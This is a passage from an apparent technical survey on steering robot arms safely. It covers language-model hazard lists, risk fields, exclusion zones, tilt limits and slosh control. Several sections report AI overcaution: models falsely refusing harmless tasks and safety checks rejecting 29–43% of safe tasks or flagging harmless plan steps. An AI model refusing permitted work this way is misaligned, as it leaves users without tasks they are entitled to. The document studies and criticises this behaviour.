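Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven models, each with a plain prompt and with the schema, before choosing GPT-4o for the main tests. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of listed hazards that are real) and recall (the share of real hazards that the model lists). In each cell below, the first number is for the plain prompt and the second is for the schema. Cost is relative to GPT-4o.

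| Model | Cost | F1 (%) | Hazards missed (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 82.8 → 86.2 | 25.0 → 7.5 | 79.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 → 38.1 | 73.9 → 60.3 | 25.6 → 9.3 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 1.1 | 91.1 → 73.8 | 13.2 → 41.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 60.6 → 77.3 | 27.0 → 23.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 99.3 → 86.6 | 0.7 → 23.6 | 10.9 → 0.8 |
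| GPT-6 | 4.4 | 93.4 → 96.2 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.7 | 77.6 → 89.5 | 6.3 → 10.8 | 0.0 → 1.6 |

The schema raised F1 for five of the seven models, but both Gemini models did much worse with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plain prompt had the best score in the comparison, but with the schema it missed nearly a quarter of the hazards. Gemini ER 2, which Google built for robots, missed 41.5%.

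We can calculate precision from F1 and the missing rate. With the schema, nearly every hazard that the two Gemini models listed was real, but they listed too few. Claude Fable 5.1 also missed more hazards with the schema, but its precision rose from about 66% to 90%, which explains its better F1. In all, four of the seven models missed more hazards with the schema, so someone who cares mainly about missed hazards would rank the two formats differently from someone who goes by F1.

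The large drop in false refusals also occurred mostly with GPT-4o. Four of the newer models never wrongly refused a task, even with a plain prompt. For those models, the schema's main benefit is that a program can use the answer directly, and a designer would have to test whether the schema lowers their recall. GPT-6 with the schema looks like the best compromise in this table, at 4.4 times the price of GPT-4o.

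### From the list to the movement

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues then used the list of hazards to steer a simulated arm. They report the *safe success rate*, the share of runs that finish the task without entering a hazardous region. Each scene had ten layouts, and they ran the set three times. The "Obstacle avoidance" method in the table below uses no language model and only keeps the arm from hitting things.

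| Safe success rate (%) | Obstacle avoidance | Task text only | Task and scene description | Image and schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee near a laptop | 10 | 47 | 7 | 60 |
| Drawer near a plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Dripping raw steak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Average of three safe scenes | 100 | 76 | 67 | 97 |
| Average of all six | 51.7 | 45.6 | 34.5 | 81.4 |

The full system averages 81.4% overall, and plain obstacle avoidance averages 51.7%. The gap is wider on the three hazardous scenes, where the full system averages 66% and plain obstacle avoidance 3%. The other half of the scenes contain no hazard, so plain obstacle avoidance gets full marks on them, which narrows the gap in the overall averages.

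The version that read only the task did fairly well with the coffee but failed completely with the plant and the steak. The laptop is the only endangered object mentioned in its task's instruction, so a model that couldn't see the scene could hardly have known about the others. More surprisingly, adding a text description made the results worse. In the drawer scenes, both text versions often failed to name the object the robot had to handle. These versions are the researchers' own simplified baselines, so the result doesn't show how Brunke and colleagues' system, which also works from labels, would have done.

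Even the full system failed in four of ten laptop runs. With the schema, GPT-4o missed only 7.5% of hazards, so most of these failures probably arose later, when the software located the objects or steered the arm around the region. In three of the ten runs, the arm didn't finish the task. The three repetitions gave identical rates in this scene, so the 60% success rate is effectively based on ten layouts.

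On a real arm, the full system safely completed all five laptop runs and four of the five steak runs. Plain obstacle avoidance safely completed one of five in each scene. The robot also refused the fork and toaster in all five runs. These runs support the simulation results but add little precision, because five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57% under a standard 95% interval.

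### What each error costs

If a hazard list leaves out the pair of cup and laptop, the planner may route the cup over the keyboard. Including a harmless pair, such as cup and chopping board, makes the robot take an unnecessary detour.

Suppose that one in 1,000 passes over the keyboard ends in a spill and that a spill ruins a laptop worth $1,000. Leaving the pair off the list of hazards then costs an average of $1 per pass. The 25-centimetre detour takes about a second, which might be worth one cent. With these invented but not absurd numbers, the detour is worth making if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1%. When the robot responds to a hazard by rerouting, it therefore makes sense to list too many hazards rather than too few.

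If a model adds `avoid_above` for every object on a crowded table, the combined restrictions can leave no path, and the robot stands still. A single needless refusal also prevents the robot from doing any of the user's task.

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) shows that safety checks can cause many needless refusals. The system checks the text of an instruction and a scene description in three layers, any of which can forbid the task: law and social values, the organisation's rules, and harm to individuals. In tests on 621 tasks, three language models with ordinary prompts accepted 61% to 86% of the unsafe ones. With SafePlan they accepted 6% to 8% of them, but they also rejected 29% to 43% of the safe tasks, all of which they had accepted with ordinary prompts.

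About 80% of those test tasks were unsafe, but the share would be much lower in a home. If 10 of 1,000 instructions were dangerous, the most accurate version would rightly refuse about nine of them and wrongly refuse about 288 harmless ones. A family would probably switch such a check off, and it would then no longer stop the dangerous instructions.

When a model checks each step of a plan separately, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that may be hot, each with a written description of the surroundings. Gemini-3-pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but only 77.3% of the safe ones. If its errors were independent, fewer than 1% of harmless 20-step plans would pass without a false alarm. On the same assumption, about a quarter of those plans would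 pass with Qwen3-32B, which recognised 93.4% of the safe actions but missed 8.2% of the unsafe ones. The test actions all involve a potential hazard, so ordinary steps would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Farag and colleagues also asked models to write whole plans, then look for hazards and revise them. This extra caution can make a weaker planner safer but less useful. Revision raised GPT-5-mini's share of plans without hazards from 61% to 70% but lowered its share of completed tasks from 80% to 61%. The share of its plans that were both safe and successful fell from 53% to 48%, while Gemini-3-pro's rose from 76% to 78%.

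### Plan steps that state their constraints

A planning program can write the hazard pairs into the plan itself. The first line below is an ordinary plan step, and the second states its constraints:

```
move(cup, table)
move(cup, table, avoid_above=laptop, keep_upright)
```

A reader can compare the second line with the objects on the table. If a phone lies next to the laptop, the list is incomplete. If the line contained `avoid_above=chopping_board`, the reader could delete that constraint. The reader can also check whether the relation fits the danger, since a lit candle must be kept out of the space below a balloon rather than above it. A simple program can do some of the checking, such as confirming that every step between picking up the cup and putting it down has the same constraints, and flagging any line where they are missing.

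Methods differ in how much this step can express. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) restricts GPT-5.5 to two types of constraint. `AxisCone` limits the direction of one axis of an object, much like `keep_upright`, and `PositionRegion` limits where the object may be. The prompt includes instructions to use as few constraints as possible and leave a margin around every region, and it covers spills, dripping, contamination and fragile objects. A fixed set of types is easy to review, but the plan won't account for a hazard that fits neither type.

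In *Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the VLM writes constraints in its own words rather than choosing from a fixed list. It attaches a sentence to a step, such as "place the banana near the apple and pear", and writes a Python function that tests whether a proposed position fits the sentence. The planner discards positions that fail. This method can express almost any constraint, but the reviewer has to trust that the sentence matches the code or read the code.

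In the banana example, the function checks only the banana's final position. The separate `move` step has the usual condition that a valid trajectory must connect its start and end points, but it includes no sentence about what to avoid on the way. A constraint in the plan therefore helps prevent spills only if it applies to the whole movement.

Kumar and colleagues' planner can also add steps that the VLM didn't write. For example, when a milk carton blocks the banana, the planner moves the carton first. The carton is then a new carried object, and nobody has listed what it endangers. A system of this kind would have to list hazard pairs again after planning, for every object that the final plan moves.

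Even a well-written step leaves out some facts. The line doesn't give the height or margin of the forbidden region, or show whether the camera found the right laptop. It may also have no effect. If a program dropped the constraint before it reached the planner, as with the unrecognised objective names in MoveIt, the printed plan would look just as safe.

### Why the text of a step can't reveal the route

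A robot can carry out the step `move(cup, table)` by moving the cup directly over the keyboard or by taking a detour around it. A check based only on this line can't distinguish the two paths, so it must either allow the dangerous one or block the safe one. Using a more capable language model for the check wouldn't help, because the line doesn't specify the path.

More formal checks have the same limitation. Besides screening instructions, Obi and colleagues have a language model write conditions for the robot's program: what must be true before each action, what must be true after it, and what must stay true throughout. For example, before the robot picks up an object, it must be at the object's location with an empty gripper. In 18 simulated tasks, such conditions caught many faulty programs, including some that referred to objects not in the room. But the conditions concern facts such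 as where an object is and whether the robot is holding it, and they apply to the states before and after an action, so they don't cover the route over the laptop between those states.

Tests of these checks also tend to leave out the route. The simulator that Farag and colleagues use skips navigation and low-level control, so a plan can get a perfect safety score whatever path the arm would take. Wu and colleagues use a VLM to inspect plans. Its input includes an image as well as the text, but the inspection happens before any path exists, and they state that their system doesn't replace motion-level safety control.

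If the step includes `avoid_above=laptop`, a text check can confirm that the plan forbids the dangerous path. But to check whether the arm's path stays out of the forbidden region, a program has to test closely spaced points along it, and somebody has to decide how far above the keyboard that region extends.

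## Turning hazards into costs over space

The hazard pair (cup, laptop, above) contains no measurements, but a motion planner needs a number for every position the cup could occupy. Someone has to decide how high the region above the laptop reaches, how far it extends past the laptop's edges, and how large a penalty a path should get for entering it.

### Giving "above" a shape

Many methods start with a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. After a segmentation program picks out the laptop's pixels, software can convert them into a *point cloud*, a set of points in space that cover the laptop's visible surfaces. Brunke and colleagues copy this cloud, lift the copy beyond the robot's reach, and fit one smooth shape around both clouds. They use superquadrics, a family of shapes that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. The formula for the shape gives a value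 below 1 inside, exactly 1 on the surface and above 1 outside. An open laptop gets one shape for the keyboard and another for the screen, because a single shape would also enclose harmless air. They build similar shapes for a total of 12 relations, including "under" and "around".

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues extend the laptop's points upward to a fixed height, forming a pillar, then divide the space into small cubes called *voxels* and count the points in each. Blurring the counts produces a density that is high inside the pillar and fades outside it. A logarithm then turns the density into a number that again equals 1 at the surface, and a constant sets how far the pillar's influence reaches. Because this method doesn't fit a shape to the points, it works for irregular objects that no simple shape fits well.

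It also matters which points the software tests. Brunke and colleagues test the position of the end effector, so the rim of a wide cup could be over the keyboard while the tested point is not. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues draw a box around the carried object, test its corners and the centres of its faces, and use the worst value. This should be enough for a cup, but on a tray 40 centimetres wide, the test points are about 20 centimetres apart, and the pillar above a phone could fit between them.

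For a robot on wheels, the region can be flat. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) marks regions in the camera image and projects them onto a floor grid. For "around", it widens an object's outline, and for "between", it fills the area a rubber band stretched around the objects would enclose. *NORM-Nav* (2026) gives the two sides of an object different costs, so the robot passes on the preferred side.

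A region can also have a graded cost instead of a single boundary. *Semantic-Enhanced Path Planning for Safety-Centric Indoor Robots Navigation* (Omer, Torta and Monteriù, 2024) uses a stepped penalty, with one value close to an obstacle, another at middle distance and a third beyond that, and also gives a smooth version. In its simulations, changing the penalty values drastically changed the robot's route to the same target, and poorly chosen values made the route needlessly long.

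### Value maps written by a language model

A person chose the penalties in that system, but in *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) a language model chooses them by writing code. Given the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the model writes a short Python program that gets the objects' locations from a vision system and then writes numbers into grids of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels. One grid attracts the hand to the drawer handle. Another repels it from the vase, typically by giving a value to every voxel within a certain radius. Further grids can set the hand's speed and orientation.

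The planner combines attraction, weighted at 2, with avoidance, weighted at 1, searches for a path, takes the first step and replans five times a second. Replanning doesn't require another query to the language model, because the same code can run on the objects' new positions.

On a real arm, VoxPoser moved to one object while staying away from another in nine of ten runs, and in eight of ten when the researchers disturbed the scene. A version that could only call ready-made movement commands never succeeded. In simulation, the hand kept a stated distance from an object in 85% to 90% of runs. Success fell to between 45% and 55% when the robot had to push an object to a goal while keeping it away from an obstacle. The pushing task is closer to the problem of a carried cup, although a pushed block is harder to control than a cup in a gripper.

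VoxPoser relies on the user to mention the vase. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for robots that reach into clutter. A VLM assigns each object in the scene a contact cost from 0 to 10, such as 3 for a toy bear and 8 for a wine glass. The method then estimates the effect of each push, since pushing the bear left may be harmless while pushing it right knocks over the glass. In simulation, this directional information raised the success rate from 57.5% to 73.75%. However, these costs describe what the arm may touch, and would be the same whether the gripper held coffee or a sponge.

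Other successors changed what the language model writes or how often the map is updated. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, classes VoxPoser's output as a cost and the output of a later system, ReKep, as a constraint. According to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), ReKep's constraints are relations between key points on objects. In *GeoManip* (2025), a VLM writes a separate cost function for each constraint on the path. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) adds up the map's values along each candidate trajectory and updates the map at every control step. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) adapts VoxPoser to wheeled robots. There the model sets only a few numbers, for example that the robot should stay 50 centimetres from a baby and slow to 60%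 speed within 30 centimetres.

### Six weights and a decay scale

Lee and colleagues compute the field with a fixed formula and use a language model only to set the formula's inputs. For each pair of a carried object and an object in the scene, the model gives six weights between 0 and 1, one each for up, down and the four horizontal directions along the workspace's axes. A cup of water can have a weight near 1 above a laptop and a much lower weight beside it. The model also sets a *decay scale*, σ, which determines how quickly the risk fades with distance. On a table, σ is typically 3 to 20 centimetres.

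For positions between the axes, the formula blends the weights. If the cup is 20 centimetres above the nearest point of the laptop's boundary and 10 centimetres to its side, the result is two thirds of the "up" weight plus one third of the sideways weight. The directions are fixed relative to the room and don't turn with the object. This works for spills, but not for a fan heater that blows hot air forwards. Lee and colleagues list the fixed directions as a limitation.

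The formula for one object is:

risk = φ(*A* × *w*) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

Here *w* is the blended weight and *d* is the distance to the object. *A* is a shielding ratio, which equals 1 when nothing stands between the two objects. The function φ stretches the scale so that the highest weights become nearly prohibitive:

φ(*u*) = 50*u* + 999,950*u*²⁰⁰

| Weight after shielding, *u* | φ(*u*) |
|---|---|
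| 0.30 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 83 |
| 0.99 | 134,000 |
| 0.99999 | 998,000 |

The power of 200 has almost no effect until *u* is close to 1. Lee and colleagues call weights from 0.70 up to 0.99 "high" and those of 0.99 or above "near-no-go". If a model outputs 0.95 instead of 0.99 for the laptop, the cost of crossing it falls by a factor of about 1,600, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

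The last factor in the formula makes risk fall with distance in every direction, including upward. With σ = 0.15 m, an unshielded cup 23 centimetres above the laptop has a risk of about 308,000, but at 70 centimetres the risk is about 19. Coffee spilled from 70 centimetres still lands on the keyboard, and probably splashes further, so the formula suits heat better than spills. The pillars used by Brunke and colleagues and by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues don't fade with height.

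### Shielding by shelves and walls

A laptop under a shelf is safe from a cup that passes above the shelf, but a simple pillar of cost above the laptop extends through the shelf and makes the robot go around anyway. Lee and colleagues account for the shelf with a shielding ratio *A*, which is the straight-line distance from the carried object to the laptop divided by the *geodesic distance*, the length of the shortest route through free space. *A* is 0.5 if the shortest free route is twice as long as the straight line, and 0 if no free route exists.

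Their laptop test has a weight of 0.99999, σ = 0.15 m and a straight-line distance of 0.230 m. A table stands over the laptop, and the shortest route around it is 0.395 m, so *A* is 0.582. They compared three versions of the formula:

| Version | φ | Decay factor | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, no shielding ratio | 998,000 | 0.309 | 308,000 |
| Geodesic distance, no shielding ratio | 998,000 | 0.031 | 31,000 |
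| Geodesic distance and shielding ratio | 29 | 0.031 | 0.9 |

The longer distance alone cuts the risk by a factor of ten, and the shielding ratio cuts it by a further factor of about 34,000. The second reduction is so large because multiplying the weight by 0.582 lowers *u* from 0.99999 to 0.582. The 200th power of 0.582 is practically zero, so only the ordinary part of φ remains.

Lee and colleagues tested two other barriers at the same straight-line distance. A wall beside a power drill lengthened the free route to 0.351 m, and a rack around a football lengthened it to 0.849 m. The ratios of straight-line distance to free-route length were 0.655 and 0.271. When they shortened the wall or shifted the table, risk stayed low behind the covered part and returned around the uncovered part.

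This steepness also makes the method sensitive to very small barriers. If a saucer 10 centimetres wide hangs halfway between the cup and the laptop, the shortest route goes to the saucer's edge and then straight down, and is 0.240 m long instead of 0.230 m. *A* is then 0.957, and the risk falls from 308,000 to about 53, although a full cup that tipped over would still soak the keyboard. Even a 1% error in the distance calculation would cut φ by 87%.

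The ratio also doesn't depend on what the barrier is made of. A cardboard sheet and a steel shelf of the same size give the same value, although a falling hammer would go through only the cardboard. For spills and drops, it might be more reliable to end the pillar at the first solid surface above the laptop and ask the language model whether that surface would stop the carried object.

### Planning in three simulated kitchens

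Lee and colleagues gave this field to a planner similar to CHOMP in three kitchen scenes from the simulator OopsieVerse. One scene provided the earlier comparison of a direct path over a laptop with a detour around it. In another, the robot carried a wine glass past a group of bottles, food packages and another glass. In the third, it carried a banana near a hot stove. The researchers scored the paths on reference fields that the planner never received. In each cell below, the first number is for the planner that considered only collisions, and the second is for the planner with the risk field.

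| Scene | Average risk | Highest risk | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile group | 0.654 → 0.014 | 0.850 → 0.153 | 0.96 → 1.86 |
| Laptop | 0.580 → 0.408 | 0.999 → 0.691 | 0.68 → 0.91 |
| Hot stove | 0.275 → 0.014 | 0.361 → 0.083 | 1.45 → 1.75 |

At the stove, a path 21% longer removed about 95% of the average risk. For the fragile group, a similar reduction required a detour nearly as long as the original path. The laptop result is much weaker, and the average overstates it because a longer path spreads its risk over more points. If those points are evenly spaced, multiplying the average by the length gives a total exposure of 0.39 for the direct path and 0.37 for the detour, a reduction of only 6%. The fall in the highest risk is more encouraging, since the cup no longer crosses the most dangerous area.

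The researchers drew the reference fields themselves: half an ellipsoid around the fragile group, a box above the laptop, and a region around the stove that fades with distance. Good scores therefore mean the planner avoided the places its designers consider dangerous. Other people might draw these regions differently, and nobody counted spills or breakages. Nothing in the scenes moved. The simulator supplied the objects' positions, so the test also excludes camera errors.

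In these experiments, the planner calculated risk only at the end effector. Suppose the hand is 25 centimetres from a person's face and holds a knife whose tip is 5 centimetres from the face. With σ = 0.15 m, the decay factor is 0.25 at the hand and 0.95 at the tip, so the planner would underestimate the risk at the tip by a factor of about four. Testing several points on the carried object, as Sosa Guzmán and colleagues do, would reduce this error. The blade's direction, which neither field represents, would need a different rule.

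### Where the weights come from, and how long the field takes

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B each agreed with human ratings on at least 27 of 30 object pairs, 15 risky and 15 safe. When Lee and colleagues compared the six directions separately, the models matched the ratings in 162, 165 and 171 of 180 cases. All three got one pair wrong in which the carried object and the scene object had swapped roles.

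These comparisons count only whether a weight is zero. A model that gave water above a laptop a weight of 0.3 would score the same as one that gave it 0.99999, yet φ is 15 for the first and 998,000 for the second. The ratings support using language models to find hazards, but not to set the weights that determine how strongly the robot avoids them. Until someone tests those weights, it would be safer to have the model choose among a few named levels and let an engineer assign a number to each.

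Computing the field is fast enough for many tasks. On a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, computing it for a scene of 20 objects in a cubic metre took 57 milliseconds with 2-centimetre voxels, or about 18 updates a second. The 1-centimetre voxels that the planning tests used took 247 milliseconds. With 100 objects and 8-millimetre voxels, the time rose to 1.8 seconds.

These times don't include recognising the objects. SAM 2.1, the best of three segmentation programs at avoiding false detections, took about 1.3 seconds per image. FastSAM-s took less than a hundredth of a second but outlined nonexistent objects in all six test scenes. Asking a language model about a new pair took about two seconds, but the answer is stored, so later lookups are almost instant. A robot could therefore prepare the weights for a familiar kitchen in advance and pause mainly when someone brought in something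 new.

### Adding up the costs

Lee and colleagues add the fields of all objects together, so a place near two fragile glasses has a higher cost than a place near one. They then add up the risk along the path, which is a reasonable model of spills because each additional centimetre over a laptop is another chance to spill.

Contact works differently, because a glass that has fallen over can't fall over again. *CaSCo* (Kumar, Liu and Sung, 2026) therefore counts the cost of each disturbed object once, however long the arm touches it. It also simulates where the object goes. Pushing a cardboard box into empty space adds only the box's risk to the path's cost, but pushing it into a vase adds the vase's risk too. The planner has to track which objects have moved and where, which makes the search much larger.

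A planner must also combine risk with path length, usually in a weighted sum such as cost = length + *k* × length inside the hazardous region. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a sum can miss reasonable compromises whatever the weights.

This happens with the cup and laptop. The direct path is 0.80 m long, with 0.54 m inside the laptop's region, and the full detour is 1.05 m long. A third path cuts two corners of the region. It is 0.97 m long, with 0.32 m inside, but it crosses only the 10-centimetre safety margin, not the laptop itself. Many people would accept this path. It beats the detour only if *k* is below about 0.27 and the direct path only if *k* is above about 0.75, so no value of *k* selects it.

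Kalavadia and colleagues minimise the larger of the two weighted terms instead of their sum. With a weight of 1 on length and 3 on length inside the region, the three paths score 1.62, 1.05 and 0.97, so the method chooses the compromise, which has the lowest score. On a graph, minimising the larger term exactly is much harder than minimising the weighted sum, so they use an approximate search. Another option is to set a limit on risk and find the shortest path that stays within that limit.

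### Soft costs and exclusion zones

A *soft cost* adds a penalty for entering a region, while an *exclusion zone* forbids entry. If the penalty is finite, a planner can still route the robot through the region when the detour around it is long enough. In Lee and colleagues' method, even a near-no-go weight produces a finite cost, and only collisions are strictly forbidden.

Rescaling the field can weaken the smaller risks further. Lee and colleagues normalise each scene's field and multiply it by 1,000 before planning. If normalising means dividing by the highest value, a single laptop rated as almost no-go lowers the values for everything else in the room. A second hazard with a weight of 0.6 has a φ of 30, which becomes about 0.03 after rescaling. If path length counts as one per metre, this is equivalent to *k* = 0.03, far below the 0.46 that would justify the detour in the cup example.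 The robot would avoid the laptop but could pass straight through the lesser hazard.

*Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera et al., 2025) uses a language model to write exclusion zones. The model turns an instruction such as "avoid the fireplace's heat" into a Python function that returns true for forbidden positions. The software fills the forbidden region with sample points, which a standard planner treats as obstacles. The method complied with the constraints in all four simulated scenarios. In two of them no permitted path existed, and the planner reported this instead of crossing the zone. The guarantee covers only the function the model wrote, so if its radius is too small, the path could still pass too close to the fire.

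*CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines hard and soft zones for robots that move around construction sites. The planner treats hard zones, such as wet concrete, as solid obstacles. Each step in a soft zone has five times the normal cost, so the robot will travel up to about four extra metres to avoid one metre inside. A language model reads the notes on each soft zone and makes the zone hard if they describe a serious enough danger. It classified all eight test cases correctly.

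In 89 planning requests with different work schedules, no path entered a hard zone. The planner found no path for 15 requests, all of which had a start or goal inside a hard zone. On one floor, the robot avoided soft zones in 79% of the cases where one was active. At the other three sites, it crossed them every time because there was no way around them.

A similar problem can arise when someone asks a robot to put coffee "next to the laptop". The goal may lie within the 10-centimetre safety margin, so a hard zone that includes the margin would make the task impossible. Penalizing the whole region instead of forbidding it would allow the task, but could also let the robot carry the cup over the keyboard when the detour is long. It seems better to forbid the space directly above the laptop and penalize paths through the margin. The robot can then set the cup down beside the laptop, but has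 to stop or ask if every route crosses the keyboard.

The choice between soft costs and exclusion zones also depends on how reliable the hazard list is. A wrongly listed hazard causes only a detour if it has a soft cost, but can block the task if it becomes an exclusion zone. Exclusion zones therefore suit severe harms that the system can identify with confidence and where stopping is better than continuing, such as carrying boiling water over a child. Soft costs suit doubtful or minor hazards, provided someone has checked how long a detour the planner will take to avoid them.

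## Keeping the carried object from tilting, sloshing or swinging

A detour around the laptop reduces the damage a spill can do. The robot can also make a spill less likely by limiting how far the cup tilts and how abruptly it moves.

### Limits on tilt and blade direction

To keep a cup upright, a programmer restricts how the gripper may rotate. Iyer, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing Projection in Manifold-Constrained Motion Planning for Real-Time Whole-Body Control*, describe the usual constraint for a mug, which may move anywhere and turn freely about the vertical axis but may rotate only slightly about the two horizontal axes. Turning a round cup about its own axis spills nothing, and leaving that rotation free makes more arm postures possible. The restriction can be a strict condition on the path or, as in Brunke and colleagues' system, a penalty on rotation.

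In MoveIt, the programmer gives a reference orientation and a tolerance for each axis. The sample code in MoveIt's *Using OMPL Constrained Planning* allows 0.4 radians per axis, or about 23 degrees. Rotations about both horizontal axes can combine to a tilt of about 32 degrees. A cup 8 cm wide with 2 cm of free rim spills at 27 degrees even when held still, so a full cup needs a tighter tolerance than the one in the sample code.

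For a knife, the constraint is on the blade's direction. Keeping the blade pointed down is the same kind of constraint as keeping an object upright. Keeping it pointed away from a person is harder, because the forbidden direction changes whenever the hand or the person moves. A program could compute the angle between the blade and the line from the hand to the person, and reject configurations where that angle is less than, say, 90 degrees. Kingston, Moll and Kavraki (2018), in *Sampling-Based Methods for Motion Planning with Constraints*, note that planners can handle such inequalities in much the same way as collision checks. How large the angle should be is partly a matter of taste, which a robot can learn from people's corrections.

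### Why random samples almost never hold the cup upright

A seven-joint arm that must hold a cup exactly upright loses two degrees of freedom. The valid configurations form a five-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, and this surface has no volume, like a sheet of paper with no thickness. Jaillet and Porta describe the probability that a random configuration lands on such a surface as "not low but null".

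A tolerance gives the surface some thickness, but not much. If every orientation of the cup were equally likely, these would be the odds of drawing an acceptable one:

| Allowed tilt | Share of random orientations |
|---|---|
| 15° | 1 in 59 |
| 5° | About 1 in 530 |
| 1° | About 1 in 13,000 |
| 0° | None |

The planner also has to discard many links, because the cup can tip between two upright configurations.

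The simplest method is *rejection sampling*, in which the planner draws random configurations and discards those that break the constraint. According to MoveIt's documentation, this can take a very long time when the constraint is restrictive.

### Projection and tolerance

One remedy is to accept a wider tolerance. Kingston and colleagues caution that the robot's controller then has to cope with the deviations, which matters when two hands grip one rigid box. A cup that isn't filled to the brim can tilt a few degrees without spilling, so a wider tolerance does no harm in this task. Tolerance is a problem only when the cup is so full that it has to be very small.

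*Projection* instead moves a random configuration onto the constraint:

1. The planner draws a configuration and computes how far the cup leans about each horizontal axis.
2. It computes the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each lean when each joint turns slightly.
3. From the Jacobian, it works out a joint movement that should cancel the lean, and applies it.
4. The Jacobian is accurate only for small movements, so some lean usually remains. The planner repeats the steps until the lean is negligible.

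To link two upright configurations, the planner takes a short step towards the second, projects the result back to an upright configuration, and repeats from there. This keeps the cup upright at closely spaced points along the whole link.

MoveIt (2020) announced projection for position constraints and said it could be quite slow. According to MoveIt's current tutorial, projection is the default when the programmer sets exactly one position or orientation constraint. For other combinations, the programmer has to turn it on.

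Computing time has since become much less of an obstacle. Iyer and colleagues project several configurations at once on an ordinary processor. Most of their plans for a seven-joint arm took less than a millisecond, 100 to 2,000 times faster than the OMPL and GPU-based planners they used for comparison. In a harder test, the arm had to steer an upright marker through a maze. Their planner took 0.032 seconds on average and solved 82% of the problems, while OMPL's took 25 seconds and solved 72%.

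A planner can also choose an upright hand pose first and then solve for the joint angles, so every sample is upright. *Fast Coordinated Bimanual Motion Planning With Hard Constraints* (2026) includes this option for two-armed robots. The planner still has to check that the arm can move smoothly between neighbouring hand poses, because inverse kinematics can return very different arm postures for them.

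These methods deal only with geometry. Iyer and colleagues assume motion slow enough to ignore dynamics, so a path that keeps the cup perfectly upright can still spill coffee if the robot follows it too fast.

### How acceleration tilts the liquid

When an upright cup accelerates steadily sideways, the liquid climbs the rear wall and its surface settles at an angle:

tan(angle) = *a* / *g*

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration and *g* is gravity, 9.81 m/s². In a cylindrical cup, the liquid rises at the wall by the radius times tan(angle). *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) uses this relation. If the radius is 4 cm and the rim is 2 cm above the resting liquid, the liquid reaches the rim when tan(angle) is 2/4. The angle is then 26.6 degrees and the acceleration is *g*/2, or about 4.9 m/s².

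Vertical acceleration changes this limit. *A Solution to Slosh-free Robot Trajectory Optimization* (Cabral Muchacho, Laha and colleagues, 2022) starts from a version of the formula that adds it to *g*. If the arm is also accelerating downwards at 3 m/s², the sideways limit falls to 3.4 m/s².

Sloshing lowers the acceleration limit further. Researchers often model the liquid as a pendulum. When the pivot of a frictionless pendulum suddenly starts to accelerate, the pendulum swings to twice the angle at which it would settle. In this model, suddenly accelerating the cup at 2.3 m/s² is enough to bring the coffee to the rim.

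The coffee in the example cup is 6 cm deep and sloshes about 3.4 times a second. Even gentle corrections by the arm can build up a wave if they come near that rate. Programmers therefore also limit *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. In the pendulum model, the overshoot disappears if the acceleration rises evenly over one full slosh, about 0.3 seconds. Reaching an acceleration of 4 m/s² in that time requires a jerk of about 13 m/s³.

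Smooth motion isn't always enough, as Hynninen and Kyrki found when they made a real arm stop suddenly while it carried water in a container that also had a 4 cm radius. They compared two controllers with the same penalty on jerk, only one of which predicted the slosh and tried to keep it within 5 degrees. With 6 cm of water, the surface tilted by 26.4 degrees without the prediction, which in the example cup would be just short of the rim. With the prediction, it tilted by 5.0 degrees, but the stop took 0.99 seconds instead of 0.72. From another point in the motion, the prediction reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees without a noticeably longer stop, since both controllers took about 0.7 seconds.

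Hynninen and Kyrki's method assumes that the liquid is level when braking begins, so the robot must already have been moving without slosh. It also treats every direction as equally safe for stopping, though they acknowledge that some directions can be more hazardous than others, for example when the cup is beside a laptop.

An object hanging from the gripper swings in the same way. If a bag hangs 30 cm below the hand and the arm suddenly accelerates at 2 m/s², the bottom of the bag can swing about 12 cm to the side. That is enough to cross the 10 cm margin around the laptop in the earlier example, even if the hand follows its path exactly.

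### Leaning the cup into the motion

Leaning the top of the cup in the direction of the acceleration can keep the rim parallel to the tilted surface of the liquid. At an acceleration of *g*/2, a lean of 26.6 degrees would keep the coffee the same distance from the rim all the way round. A rule that the cup must stay strictly upright would forbid this lean, as would a 15-degree limit on tilt.

Cabral Muchacho and colleagues compute such motions by treating the cup as a weight on an imaginary pendulum and letting the robot move the pivot. *Geometric Slosh-Free Tracking for Robotic Manipulators* (2024) also couples the container's rotation to its acceleration. Leaning also helps with trays, where the cup can slide and the liquid can slosh. *Optimal Feed-Forward Control for Robotic Transportation of Solid and Liquid Materials* (2023) addresses both problems together. With a friction coefficient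 of 0.3, a cup on a level tray starts to slide at 2.9 m/s², well below the steady acceleration that would bring the coffee to the rim.

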